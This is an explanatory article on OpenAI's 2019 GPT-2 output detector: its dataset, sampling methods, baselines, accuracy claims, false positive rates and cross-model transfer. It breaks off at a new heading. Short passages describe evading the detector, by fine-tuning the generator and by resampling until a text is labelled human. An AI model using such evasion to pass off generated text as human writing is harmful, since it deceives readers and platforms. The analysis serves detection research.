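# OpenAI's RoBERTa-based GPT-2 output detector (2019): reported accuracy and its limits

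## The GPT-2 output dataset and the first, simpler detectors

The GPT-2 output detector, which OpenAI released in November 2019, classifies a passage of English as either human writing or the output of GPT-2, the language model OpenAI had announced that February. OpenAI built the detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa (training it further on one narrow task). RoBERTa is a language model that reads text in both directions but does not generate it. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the release, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) put the detector's accuracy at approximately 95% on text from the largest GPT-2.

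OpenAI released the detector at the end of a nine-month staged release of GPT-2. It published the model in four sizes, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model): 124M in February 2019, 355M in May, 774M in August and 1.5B in November. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI had named misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam among the uses it feared, and the pauses gave it time to look for such misuse before releasing the next size. The harm the larger models could do depended partly on whether anyone could recognise their text, and OpenAI wrote in May that it hoped research on bias, detection and misuse would give it the confidence to publish them. Outside researchers could not study the output of models they had no access to, so in May OpenAI released a large set of texts from all four sizes, including the two it was still withholding,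 together with some simple detectors as baselines for others to beat.

### Three ways of sampling text

GPT-2 generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in a vocabulary of about 50,000, and a separate sampling method picks one. Text from the same model has different statistical patterns under different sampling methods, so a detection result for GPT-2 means little unless the sampling method is known.

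Suppose only five words can come next, with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens this distribution. At temperature 1, the program draws each word with the probability the model gave it. Top-K sampling keeps only the K most probable words, so K = 2 keeps the first two, whose probabilities sum to 0.80. Nucleus sampling, or Top-P, keeps the smallest set of most probable words whose total probability reaches P, so P = 0.9 keeps the first three (0.50 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.90). Both methods then divide each remaining probability by the sum of those remaining, so that the total is 1 again.

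| Word | Temperature 1 | Top-K, K = 2 | Nucleus, P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.556 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0.111 |
| D | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The number of words that nucleus sampling keeps varies from step to step. If word A alone had had a probability of 0.95, the nucleus would have contained only that word, while Top-K with K = 2 would still have kept two.

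Truncation is meant to remove the tail of the distribution. Words D and E are each unlikely, but one of them is drawn one time in ten on average, and in a real vocabulary the tail contains thousands of tokens. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, explain that words drawn from this tail often produce the odd or contradictory phrases that human readers notice. OpenAI used Top-K truncation for the samples it showcased in its February announcement. Top-K text was thus closer to what a GPT-2 user would have published in early 2019, although temperature 1 text better reflected what the model had learned.

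### The output dataset

The human-written part of the dataset consists of 250,000 documents from WebText, the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. OpenAI collected these pages from Reddit links that had earned at least three points of "karma" from other users. For each of the four model sizes, OpenAI added 250,000 samples at temperature 1 and 250,000 with Top-K 40, for a total of two million machine-written training texts. Each set also has a validation split of 5,000 texts, for tuning a detector, and a test split of another 5,000. The file names use slightly different parameter counts (117M, 345M, 762M and 1542M) for the same four models.

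OpenAI's descriptions of the human texts do not quite agree. In the repository, OpenAI wrote that they come from the WebText test set, which was held back from GPT-2's training, but in its May announcement it described them as a subset of the corpus "used to train GPT-2". The repository description is probably correct because it explicitly separates the test set from the training set. The difference matters for detection because a language model tends to give higher probability to text it has trained on, and one of OpenAI's two baselines relies on that probability.

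Drawing the human texts from the same source as the model's training data makes the test harder and fairer. Ippolito and colleagues did the same so that a classifier could not succeed merely by telling one genre from another. They also measured the effect of this choice on GLTR, a 2019 tool that examines how highly a language model ranks each word of a text. GLTR had scored an AUROC of 0.87 in its developers' test, where the human texts were children's books, scientific abstracts and newspaper articles. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With human texts from WebText, Ippolito and colleagues got between 0.52 and 0.56 from the same method.

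Two surveys agree that OpenAI also released nucleus samples for product reviews, but the evidence for web text conflicts. Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2020), who ran experiments on the nucleus texts, say in *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* that OpenAI released full sets for both, each with 250,000 samples for training and 5,000 each for validation and testing. According to *Machine Generated Text* (2022), a later survey, nucleus samples exist for the reviews, but the web-text part has only the temperature 1 and Top-K 40 settings. The May release, as OpenAI described it, did not include nucleus samples. OpenAI's file list for the WebText comparison contains none, and Solaiman and colleagues count nucleus sampling among the methods that appeared only after February 2019. OpenAI certainly had nucleus samples by November, since the released detector was trained on a mixture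 of temperature 1 and nucleus outputs, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 Output Detector* documentation.

In 2022 the dataset was still the most common test set in research on machine-generated text, according to *Machine Generated Text*, although OpenAI had already moved on to GPT-3.

### Word frequencies and logistic regression

OpenAI's better baseline uses no language model at all. It turns each document into a list of numbers, one for every word and every pair of adjacent words, by a weighting known as TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). In its textbook form the number for a term is

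tf × log(N / n),

where tf is how often the term occurs in the document, N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number of documents that contain the term. A word found in every document gets log 1 = 0 and drops out. A word found in one document out of a thousand gets about 6.9 for each occurrence, so the weighting favours terms that set a document apart.

Logistic regression then multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and converts the sum s into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), that the document is machine-written. If the probability is above one half, the detector labels the document "machine". Training on the example texts gives positive weights to terms that GPT-2 overuses and negative weights to terms it underuses. The method ignores meaning and, apart from the word pairs, word order, so it labels a text that contradicts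 itself in every sentence as human if the vocabulary is typical of human writing.

Clark, Radford and Wu reported these accuracies in the analysis that OpenAI published with the dataset. Half of the test texts were written by people and half by machine, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| GPT-2 size | Temperature 1 | Top-K 40 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 88.29% | 96.79% | 8.50 |
| 355M | 88.94% | 95.22% | 6.28 |
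| 774M | 77.16% | 94.43% | 17.27 |
| 1.5B | 74.31% | 92.69% | 18.38 |

Larger models were generally harder to detect. At temperature 1, nearly all of the decline in accuracy came in one drop of about 12 points between the 355M and 774M models, and the 355M model was marginally easier to detect than the 124M model. With Top-K 40, accuracy fell by only four points across a twelvefold increase in model size.

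Clark and colleagues traced the gap between the two sampling methods to parts of speech. They put the gap at 8 to 18 points, though in their own figures it is only 6 for the 355M model. Text generated with truncation has too few proper nouns and too many pronouns, which are more generic. This happens because a particular person's surname is seldom among the 40 most likely next tokens, while "he" or "she" often is. Ippolito and colleagues found the same distortion in the vocabulary as a whole, which gives a detector that counts words a very clear signal. In their Top-K samples, the 500 most common tokens accounted for up to 80% of the text, whereas human writing, nucleus samples and untruncated samples all needed at least 1,100 tokens to cover as much.

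When they retested the idea on the 774M model, the ordering stayed the same but accuracy fell. Logistic regression on 192-token texts, using plain token counts instead of TF-IDF, reached 79% on Top-K 40, 60% on nucleus samples with P = 0.96 and 59% on untruncated samples. Human judges did worst on Top-K text, which the classifier detected best. University students who had first worked through ten examples scored 64% on Top-K, 71% on untruncated text and 77% on nucleus samples. Truncation had removed the mistakes that people look for but left a statistical imbalance that they do not notice.

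The method is less accurate on short texts because they have fewer words to count. Clark and colleagues put accuracy about 15 percentage points lower on documents of 500 characters, the length of a long paragraph. A drop of that size would reduce accuracy on the 1.5B model at temperature 1 from 74% to about 59%, not far above guessing.

The highest accuracy in the table, 92.69%, means that roughly one text in fourteen gets the wrong label. OpenAI estimated in August 2019 that a deployed system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy on a variety of generations. The method has still remained in use because it needs little compute and runs quickly. For example, rasbt's later *TF-IDF Logistic Regression AI-Text Detector* combines word-level TF-IDF features with logistic regression and then rescales the scores.

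### A threshold on probability

The other baseline puts GPT-2 itself to work as a measuring instrument. A language model that can generate text can also score it, by computing how probable each token was given the tokens before it. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the total log probability of the text:

log p(text) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

The detector compares this total with a threshold. Solaiman and colleagues call the approach "zero-shot" because it requires no classifier training, though someone still has to choose the threshold. According to Ippolito and colleagues, the detector labels a text machine-written if its likelihood is closer to the average for machine texts than to the average for human texts.

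The five-word example shows how the sampling method changes the score. With natural logarithms, word A contributes −0.69 and word E contributes −3.22. Over many draws, the average score per word is −1.24 with temperature 1 sampling, −1.04 with nucleus sampling at P = 0.9, and −0.88 with Top-K sampling at K = 2. The last two averages are higher because those methods cannot pick the words with the lowest scores. *DetectGPT* (2023), a paper on a later probability-based detector, states more generally that both kinds of truncation raise the average log likelihood of the generated text.

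Clark and colleagues found that GPT-2 assigned lower probability to its own temperature 1 samples than to human documents, and higher probability to its Top-K 40 samples. A perfect model's untruncated samples would be indistinguishable from human text on this score. GPT-2 presumably gave too much probability to unlikely words, so sampling without truncation produced them more often than people write them. A detector that uses this score must therefore flag low-scoring documents to catch temperature 1 text and high-scoring documents to catch Top-K text. A rule set for Top-K text can be expected to do worse than chance on temperature 1 text, which makes this an early and clear example of a detector failing across sampling methods.

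Clark and colleagues used the 1.5B model to score its own Top-K 40 samples and got 81.8% accuracy, against 92.69% for word frequencies. A bigger scoring model did not help much on Top-K samples. The 124M model recognised the 1.5B model's Top-K text as well as the 1.5B model did, and the 1.5B model was rather poor at recognising the 124M model's output. Bigger scoring models did better on temperature 1 samples.

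OpenAI reported that the probability baseline underperforms the word-frequency one. That holds for Top-K text but looks doubtful for the rest. Clark and colleagues' later figures imply about 76% for the probability method on temperature 1 samples from the 1.5B model, slightly above the 74.31% in the table for word frequencies. The retest by Ippolito and colleagues shows the same pattern more clearly. On untruncated text, the probability threshold scored 65% and word counts 59%, while on Top-K text the threshold scored 61% and word counts 79%. Word counts have a large advantage mainly when truncation has distorted the vocabulary.

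### Fine-tuning on Amazon reviews

All of these tests used text generated by GPT-2 as OpenAI published it, but an adversary could modify the model. To test the effect of a simple change, OpenAI fine-tuned the 1.5B model on Amazon product reviews and ran the existing detectors on its output. It also released these samples.

The word-frequency baseline fell from 92.7% to 70.2% on Top-K 40 reviews. Clark and colleagues attributed about half of the drop to length, since reviews are shorter than WebText documents, which leaves some 11 points for the change in the writing itself. (They call these figures "detection rates", but the 92.7% is the accuracy from their table.) The probability baseline, which still used the original GPT-2 for scoring, fell less on Top-K text, from 81.8% to 76.2%, and so became the more accurate of the two. On temperature 1 samples it fell 13 points to 63.2%. The reversal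 on Top-K reviews would be expected if the word weights partly reflected how GPT-2 imitates web pages, since those patterns would help little on reviews.

Solaiman and colleagues' November report puts the probability baseline's accuracy on Top-K 40 text between 83% and 85%, while Clark and colleagues' repository gives 81.8%. Neither document explains this small difference, which may reflect a later run or a different mix of model sizes. The report also states that accuracy "drops to 76%" after fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, without naming the detector. The figure seems to be for the probability baseline, because the sentence comes directly after the report discusses that method and mentions that the original model still does the detecting, and the repository gives 76.2% for it. Readers who have just seen 93% for the word-frequency detector may think the 76% is for that detector. Its accuracy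 after fine-tuning was 70.2%, so fine-tuning hurt OpenAI's better baseline more than the report suggests.

Solaiman and colleagues concluded that an adversary could evade a static system. A defender can retrain the detector on the new kind of text, but needs enough examples of it. In 2020, Jawahar and colleagues trained a RoBERTa detector on the Amazon reviews. It reached 90% accuracy with about 15,000 examples of each class for Top-K reviews, 50,000 for nucleus reviews and 200,000 for those sampled without truncation.

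## What "approximately 95% accuracy" measures

For its November release, OpenAI switched from word counts to RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on English text to predict randomly hidden words from the words on either side. To turn such a model into a classifier, developers normally add a small layer that converts its internal representation of a passage into two probabilities, "human" and "machine", then train the layer and the model together on labelled examples. The penalty for each example is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. It is 0.01 for a confident correct answer (p = 0.99), 0.69 for an even guess and 4.6 for a confident mistake (p = 0.01), so confident mistakes have the most influence on training.

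OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa-base (125M parameters) and RoBERTa-large (about 355M) to distinguish the output of the 1.5B GPT-2 from WebText documents. It released both sets of weights and a small program that opens a web page where users can paste in text and see the prediction. OpenAI expected these weights, trained on the mixture of temperature 1 and nucleus samples, to generalise well to other sampling methods.

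Later papers describe the training data differently from OpenAI. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark for detectors, and *Who Writes What* (2025) both list greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token), Top-K with K = 50, and fully random sampling. OpenAI's description is the better source. The public dataset doesn't match the later list either, since its Top-K samples use K = 40.

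### The test behind the figure

Solaiman and colleagues tested their detectors on 5,000 WebText documents and 5,000 GPT-2 samples, none of them used in training. Each example was 510 tokens long, or roughly 360 words by their conversion of 100 RoBERTa tokens to about 70 English words. They describe this setup for experiments that varied model size and sampling method, and the approximately 95% figure presumably comes from the same kind of test.

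On 10,000 texts, 95% accuracy means about 500 wrong labels. Chance variation in a sample of that size is only about 0.4 percentage points either way, so the test was large enough. The difficulty is that OpenAI did not say which texts got the wrong labels. When half the texts are human, accuracy is the average of two rates:

accuracy = ½ × detection rate + ½ × (1 − false positive rate).

On a test with equal numbers of human and machine texts, a detector has 95% accuracy if it catches every machine text but wrongly flags 10% of human texts, or if it flags no human texts but misses 10% of machine texts. OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear how the errors were split between the two. OpenAI calls the figure "accuracy" in its report but refers to "detection rates of ~95%" in its release announcement. Taken literally, a detection rate covers only the machine-written half of the test, but OpenAI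 seems to have used the two terms interchangeably.

It is also unclear which detector the 95% refers to. The grid covers only RoBERTa-large. Each detector in it was trained on samples from one model size and one sampling method, whereas the released detectors were trained on a mixture. The closest results are for a detector trained on nucleus samples from the 1.5B model and tested on text from that model, and they range from 94.4% to 96.4% depending on how the test text was sampled. "Approximately 95%" therefore looks like a rounded summary of several results. Hugging Face's *RoBERTa Base OpenAI Detector*, the documentation page for the smaller released model, repeats the 95% without mentioning that the detailed results are for the larger one.

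### Shorter texts

Like the word-frequency baseline, the RoBERTa detector is less accurate on short texts. Solaiman and colleagues found that its accuracy passed 90% at about 100 tokens (70 words, longer than a typical social media post) and kept rising with length.

Part of the detector's weakness on short texts came from its training data. OpenAI clearly raised accuracy on short inputs by training on passages of random length instead of a fixed length. Word dropout gave a smaller improvement. It replaces a percentage of the training tokens with an unknown-word marker, which presumably stops the classifier from relying on a few telltale words. OpenAI saw a similar gain from running the detector on several sections of a text and combining the results, instead of feeding in the whole text at once.

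Jawahar and colleagues trained a RoBERTa detector on 15,000 Amazon reviews generated with nucleus sampling and 15,000 written by people, then read 100 machine-written reviews that it had labelled human. They judged 73 of these fluent enough to confuse people, and 27 of the 73 were very short, with a median of 24 words. Another ten contained factual errors, such as a review that cast Harrison Ford in a Dracula film. A reader who knows films would catch that mistake, but a classifier trained on the wording of reviews cannot check it.

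### Independent checks on GPT-2 text

No outside group appears to have published an exact rerun of OpenAI's test. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2020) came closest in *Neural Deepfake Detection with Factual Structure of Text*. They trained their own RoBERTa-base on 500,000 texts, a mix of WebText documents and nucleus samples (P = 0.96) from the 1.5B GPT-2, with a maximum length of 512 tokens. It reached 90.10% accuracy on 10,000 test texts. That is about five points below OpenAI's figure, but they used the smaller RoBERTa and the sampling method that OpenAI found hardest to detect.

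Dugan and colleagues tested the weights that OpenAI released on GPT-2 text they generated in eight genres, including news, recipes and poetry. They set the decision threshold separately for each genre so that the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human texts. RoBERTa-large then detected 96.3% of the GPT-2 texts, and RoBERTa-base detected 84.0%. With equal numbers of human and GPT-2 texts, these rates would give accuracies of about 95.7% for the large detector, close to OpenAI's claim, and 89.5% for the base detector, close to the result of Zhong and colleagues. The 95% figure therefore seems sound for the large detector on GPT-2 text of reasonable length, but about five points too high for the base one.

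The benchmark also supplies the false positive rates missing from OpenAI's report. At the usual threshold of 0.5, Dugan and colleagues measured average rates of 6.59% for the base detector and 2.91% for the large one, but the rates vary widely by genre. To hold false positives at 5%, the base detector needed a threshold of 0.032 on news and 0.998 on poetry. At 0.5, it therefore wrongly flags fewer than 5% of human-written news articles and more than 5% of human-written poems. Dugan and colleagues advise calibrating any such detector on human text of the relevant kind before using it.

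Other evidence is more limited. Jawahar and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which the RoBERTa detector caught 97.44% of machine texts before any were disguised, but that detection rate leaves out human texts. In the Hugging Face forum post *Can't Replicate GPT-2 Output Detector Demo Results*, Lancheres reported getting "drastically different results" from the online demo and asked which data OpenAI had trained it on, but gave no figures. The ecosyste.ms index *openai/gpt-2-output-dataset issues and pull requests* lists similar questions from users of OpenAI's repository, including one about the training methodology and one about getting different results on a local machine and a server. These differences may reflect software versions or settings as much as any fault in the original result.

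### Is the generator its own best detector?

OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-2 as a detector and found that RoBERTa was consistently more accurate at equal size, though it published no figures for the GPT-2 version. This went against a prominent result from earlier that year. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built GROVER, a model that writes news articles from details such as a headline, date and author, and concluded that the best detector of GROVER's articles was GROVER itself, at 92% accuracy.

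Each detector was trained on 5,000 human-written and 5,000 machine-written articles and tested on another 8,000. The table shows each detector's accuracy on articles from the largest GROVER model. The last row comes from Zhong and colleagues, who later ran RoBERTa on the same news data.

| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GROVER-Mega | 1.5B | 91.6% |
| GROVER-Large | 355M | 79.5% |
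| GPT-2 | 355M | 70.1% |
| BERT-Large | 340M | 68.0% |
| GROVER-Base | 124M | 71.3% |
| GPT-2 | 124M | 67.7% |
| BERT-Base | 110M | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125M | 80.7% |

GROVER-Mega's size contributed a lot to its 92%, since it is more than four times as large as any other model in the table. At comparable sizes, GROVER still scored 4 to 12 points higher than GPT-2 and BERT, an earlier model that, like RoBERTa, processes text in both directions.

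Zellers and colleagues attributed the advantage to "inductive bias", meaning that a detector built like the generator models language in the same way. This helps it detect truncation. If a generator samples with P = 0.96, every token comes from the top 96% of its probability distribution. If human writers choose words from the remaining 4% of the distribution 4% of the time, the chance that a human text of n tokens contains no such word is 0.96ⁿ, which is about 1.7% for 100 tokens and one in 700 million for 500. The absence of these words is therefore strong evidence that a long text is machine-written, but a detector can use it only if its own model places roughly the same words in the bottom 4%. Text generated without truncation can also be detected, because it drifts further from human writing as it gets longer. Detection was hardest when P was between about 0.94 and 0.98.

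OpenAI's explanation for the opposite result, given by Solaiman and colleagues, is that models such as RoBERTa are more powerful for detection because they can use the words on both sides of each position. A detector can do this because it has the whole text. They argued that the same ability is of little use for generation, where a model like GPT-2 has to work from left to right because the later words do not exist yet.

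Later evidence supports OpenAI, at least for small models. On GROVER's own articles, RoBERTa-base beat GROVER-Base by more than nine points and did slightly better than GROVER-Large, which has almost three times as many parameters. The comparison slightly favours RoBERTa, because Zellers and colleagues reported each detector at the truncation setting that was hardest for it, while Zhong and colleagues fixed P at 0.96, but this difference is unlikely to account for nine points. RoBERTa did not exist when Zellers and colleagues first published their paper in May 2019, so they used BERT to represent models that read in both directions, which it turned out to do poorly.

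Jawahar and colleagues note that Zellers and colleagues did not test whether BERT is the best detector of text written by BERT, which they would need to do to show that generators in general are best at spotting their own text. None of these experiments compares GROVER-Mega with a RoBERTa of the same size, so GROVER-Mega's 92% remains the highest score in the table. Similarity to the generator may also matter more when examples are scarce, and Zellers and colleagues trained on far fewer examples than OpenAI had available.

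Zellers and colleagues used their result to argue for publishing generators. They wrote that if developers keep these models private, defenders will have little recourse against an attacker who trains one anyway, and training GROVER-Mega had cost only about $25,000. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release helps defence, but replied that it also enables misuse and that the defences can be breached. The RoBERTa result further weakens the case for release. If a separate model detects the text better, defenders need the generator itself less than they need a large supply of its output, which OpenAI's May dataset provided.

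### Why 95% is too low for standalone use

OpenAI stated in its announcement that 95% was not accurate enough for "standalone detection". It did not publish a calculation, but the main reason is that half of the test texts were machine-written, while the share on most websites in 2019 would have been far smaller. Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when the detector is run on a very large number of human texts.

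Suppose a platform checks 10,000 texts, of which 100 are machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It flags 95 of the machine-written texts and 495 of the 9,900 human texts. Of these 590 flagged texts, about 16% are machine-written. If half of the 10,000 texts were machine-written, the same detector would flag 4,750 machine-written texts and 250 human texts, and 95% of its flags would be right.

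The calculation also shows why it matters that the errors aren't broken down into false positives and misses. The first three rows below describe detectors with 95% accuracy on OpenAI's balanced test. The last row uses 99.9%, the lower end of OpenAI's August estimate for a deployed system.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Machine texts flagged (of 100) | Human texts flagged (of 9,900) | Flags that are right |
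|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 100 | 990 | 9% |
| 95% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 90% | 0% | 90 | 0 | 100% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | about 100 | about 10 | 91% |

Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives, but the detector then misses more machine-generated texts. Dugan and colleagues therefore fix the false positive rate first and report how many machine-generated texts a detector catches at that rate.

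### Judging a source instead of a text

A detector that is too unreliable for judging single texts can still help assess an account or a network that publishes many. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC), who worked with OpenAI on the release, made this point in an appendix to Solaiman and colleagues' report. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and ran GROVER's detector on the results. In this small test, the detector missed most of the machine-written texts but labelled nearly all of the human-written ones correctly. They argued that with such a detector, even one or two flags per hundred texts would justify reasonable suspicion of the source.

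The argument depends on a false positive rate close to zero. If an account has 1,000 posts, all machine-written, a detector that catches only 2% of them flags 20. If the detector wrongly flags one human text in 10,000, a human account of the same size would be expected to produce 0.1 flags, so 20 flags are strong evidence of machine writing. At the 2.91% false positive rate that Dugan and colleagues measured for OpenAI's large detector, the human account would be expected to produce about 29 flags, so 20 would not suggest machine writing.

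OpenAI's detector could still separate the two accounts by the share of posts it flags. It would flag around 950 of 1,000 posts if GPT-2 wrote them all and they were long enough. An investigator would have to compare the share of flagged posts with the usual share for human writers of the same kind. Even then, errors can cluster. One user of OpenAI's repository complained that the detector often labelled simplified English as AI output. If that is right, the detector could wrongly flag post after post by a person who writes in that style, and adding more posts would only strengthen the wrong conclusion.

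### What OpenAI recommended

OpenAI proposed combining the detector with metadata, human judgment and public education. Metadata here means information about how a text was written and posted, such as the time taken to write it, the number of accounts that share an internet address, and the links between those accounts. These signals do not depend on the quality of the writing. Solaiman and colleagues reasoned that if generators' output came to match the distribution of human text, no analysis of content alone would be enough. They did not consider metadata a complete solution either.

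OpenAI supported the use of human judgment by citing a test in which GLTR's display of word rankings raised untrained readers' accuracy in detecting synthetic text from 54% to 72%. Those readers found it easier to recognise a text as very probably synthetic than to be confident that it was not. To support public education, OpenAI cited surveys by Cornell University researchers in which many people who noticed inaccuracies in GPT-2's news stories explained them away and still found the stories plausible.

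OpenAI acknowledged that publishing the detector would also help people evade it, but released it to support research on detection. The simplest way to evade it, which requires no technical insight, is to generate several versions of a text, run each through the detector and post only one that it labels human. If 5% of GPT-2's texts escape detection, this takes about 20 automated attempts on average. Hugging Face's page for the base model lists evasion as misuse and warns against using the detector to accuse students of having used ChatGPT, which OpenAI never trained it to detect.

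## How accuracy changes with model size and sampling method

A person checking a suspicious text rarely knows which size of GPT-2 produced it or how it was sampled. To measure how much this matters, Solaiman and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large 12 times, once for each combination of the four model sizes and three sampling methods (temperature 1, Top-K 40 and nucleus). For the nucleus texts, they drew P at random between 0.8 and 1.0. They tested each detector on all 12 kinds of text, which gave 144 accuracies, each measured on a balanced set of 10,000 texts.

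The table shows part of that grid: accuracy on text from the 1.5B model, for detectors trained on the smallest and the largest GPT-2.

| Training text | Temperature 1 | Top-K 40 | Nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, 124M | 85.0% | 50.2% | 56.1% |
| Temperature 1, 1.5B | 96.6% | 70.8% | 77.2% |
| Top-K 40, 124M | 50.7% | 89.5% | 62.9% |
| Top-K 40, 1.5B | 50.2% | 99.1% | 73.3% |
| Nucleus, 124M | 88.9% | 75.4% | 79.3% |
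| Nucleus, 1.5B | 94.4% | 96.4% | 96.0% |

Detectors trained on text from one model size and tested on text from another were 10 to 17 percentage points less accurate than detectors trained on text that matched the test text. A mismatch in sampling method lowered accuracy by 19 to 46 points, unless the training text came from nucleus sampling, in which case the drop was under three points.

### Misses and false positives

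On a balanced test, the formula for accuracy can be rewritten as

accuracy = 50% + ½ × (detection rate − false positive rate).

A detector therefore scores 50% whenever it flags human and machine texts equally often, whether it flags half of each or almost none of either. OpenAI published only accuracies, but the grid puts limits on the two error rates. OpenAI presumably tested each detector on the same human texts with the same threshold in all 12 tests, since the test split of its dataset holds exactly 5,000 WebText documents. If so, a detector's false positive rate is the same in every test, and its best score sets an upper limit on that rate.

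For example, the detector trained on Top-K text from the 1.5B model scored 99.3% on Top-K text from the 124M model. Even if every mistake in that test was a false positive, it wrongly flagged at most 1.4% of human texts. Its 50.2% on temperature 1 text from the 1.5B model puts its detection rate there only 0.4 points above its false positive rate, so it caught less than 2% of that text. It was labelling nearly everything human. The same arithmetic gives these ranges for three of the detectors, again on text from the 1.5B model:

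| Training text | False positive rate | Detection rate, temperature 1 | Detection rate, Top-K 40 | Detection rate, nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, 124M | at most 1.6% | 70–72% | 0.4–2% | 12–14% |
| Top-K 40, 1.5B | at most 1.4% | 0.4–1.8% | 98–100% | 47–48% |
| Nucleus, 1.5B | at most 5.8% | 89–95% | 93–99% | 92–98% |

The detector trained on nucleus samples from the 1.5B model probably has a false positive rate close to the maximum its accuracy allows. Text from the 124M model is the easiest to recognise, and a detector trained on that model's nucleus samples was 99.3% accurate when tested on them. The 1.5B nucleus detector was 96.9% accurate in the same test. If it also identified nearly all the 124M samples, most of its errors were on human texts, and it wrongly flagged about 5% of those. The detector that handled unfamiliar sampling methods best would then also have been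 the most likely of these three to flag human writing. Dugan and colleagues later measured a lower average false positive rate for the released large detector, though on different human texts.

Ippolito and colleagues observed the same kind of failure directly. They trained BERT-large detectors on 192-token texts from the 774M model and recorded the average probability of "machine" that each detector gave to a test set. About half of each set was machine-written, so the average should have been near 50%. The detector trained on untruncated text averaged 7.3% on the Top-K set, with an accuracy of 47.8%. The detector trained on Top-K text averaged 14.5% on the untruncated set, with an accuracy of 43.8%. By the formula above, accuracies below 50% mean that the detectors flagged human texts more often than machine texts, by about 4 and 12 percentage points respectively.

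A badly placed threshold may explain some of OpenAI's 50% accuracy results. On Top-K text, Ippolito and colleagues' matching detector had an AUROC of 0.99 but an accuracy of only 88%, so it ranked the texts almost perfectly but its threshold was badly placed. Some of OpenAI's detectors that scored 50% may still have ranked machine text above human text, but OpenAI published no AUROC for them. To find a better threshold, a user would need samples of the new kind of text.

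### The effect of model size

Solaiman and colleagues concluded that larger models' outputs are harder to detect, and the detector's results support this. When the training and test texts came from the same model and sampling method, accuracy on nucleus text fell from 99.3% for the 124M model to 98.5% and 97.9% for the two intermediate sizes and 96.0% for the 1.5B model. From the smallest model to the largest, it fell from 99.2% to 96.6% at temperature 1 and from 99.9% to 99.1% with Top-K. These drops are much smaller than the 14 points that the word-frequency baseline lost at temperature 1, but the detector's error rate on nucleus text still rose nearly sixfold, from 0.7% to 4.0%.

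OpenAI wrote that detectors perform best when trained on text from a larger model. Its results support this when a detector is tested on text from a different model size. With nucleus sampling, a detector trained on text from the 124M model was 79.3% accurate on text from the 1.5B model, while one trained on the 1.5B model's text was 96.9% accurate on the 124M model's. Presumably the small model makes cruder mistakes, and a detector that learns to rely on them finds fewer in the large model's text.

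The detector trained on nucleus text from the 774M model was more accurate on average than the one trained on nucleus text from the largest model, 1.5B (97.2% against 96.4%), and did better on nine of the 12 kinds of text. The 1.5B-trained detector's scores varied the least in the grid, from 94.4% to 97.1%. It did better than the 774M-trained detector only on text from the 1.5B model, by 0.1 to 1.0 points. It was reasonable for OpenAI to want that advantage in November 2019, because anyone could now download the 1.5B model and had little reason to use a smaller one.

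### Why nucleus text transferred best

Solaiman and colleagues describe nucleus text as the hardest to classify, but it differed little from temperature 1 text when detectors were trained and tested on the same sampling method. Accuracy for the 1.5B model was 96.0% on nucleus text and 96.6% at temperature 1, and for the 124M model nucleus text was very slightly easier. Detectors trained on temperature 1 text did worse on Top-K text than on nucleus text, and those trained on Top-K text did worst at temperature 1. Jawahar and colleagues, working with Amazon reviews, needed four times as many training examples for untruncated text as for nucleus text.

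Nucleus samples lie between temperature 1 and Top-K samples. GPT-2 assigns lower probability to its own temperature 1 samples than to human text, and higher probability to its Top-K samples, so a detector trained on only one of these kinds can succeed by looking for deviations in one direction. OpenAI generated its nucleus samples with P between 0.8 and 1.0, so some were almost untruncated, while others had up to a fifth of the probability removed at each step. A detector trained on them probably had to learn the signs of both truncated and nearly untruncated text.

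A detector's accuracy depends on the range of P in its training text. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, trained RoBERTa-base detectors on text from Llama-3.2-3B, a small 2024 model, under 37 sampling settings. Detectors trained on nucleus text with P between 0.3 and 0.95 averaged only 77% on untruncated text, while those trained with P close to 1 did well across most settings. Ippolito and colleagues used a single P of 0.96, and their nucleus detector still scored between 78% and 81% on all three sampling methods.

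In *Cross-Domain Detection of GPT-2-Generated Technical Text*, Rodriguez, Hay and colleagues (2022) treat Ippolito and colleagues' results as a game in which the defender chooses the training text and the adversary chooses the sampling method. Nucleus sampling is the safest choice for both sides, as it is in OpenAI's results for the 1.5B model. In OpenAI's results, a detector trained on nucleus text is at least 94.4% accurate, but accuracy can fall to 70.8% after training on temperature 1 text and 50.2% after training on Top-K text. An adversary who uses nucleus sampling limits the best detector to 96.0%, compared with 96.6% for temperature 1 and 99.1% for Top-K. If both sides choose well, accuracy is between 94.4% and 96.0%, close to OpenAI's headline figure. This range applies only if the adversary uses one of these three methods and GPT-2 as OpenAI published it.

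### People and classifiers miss different texts

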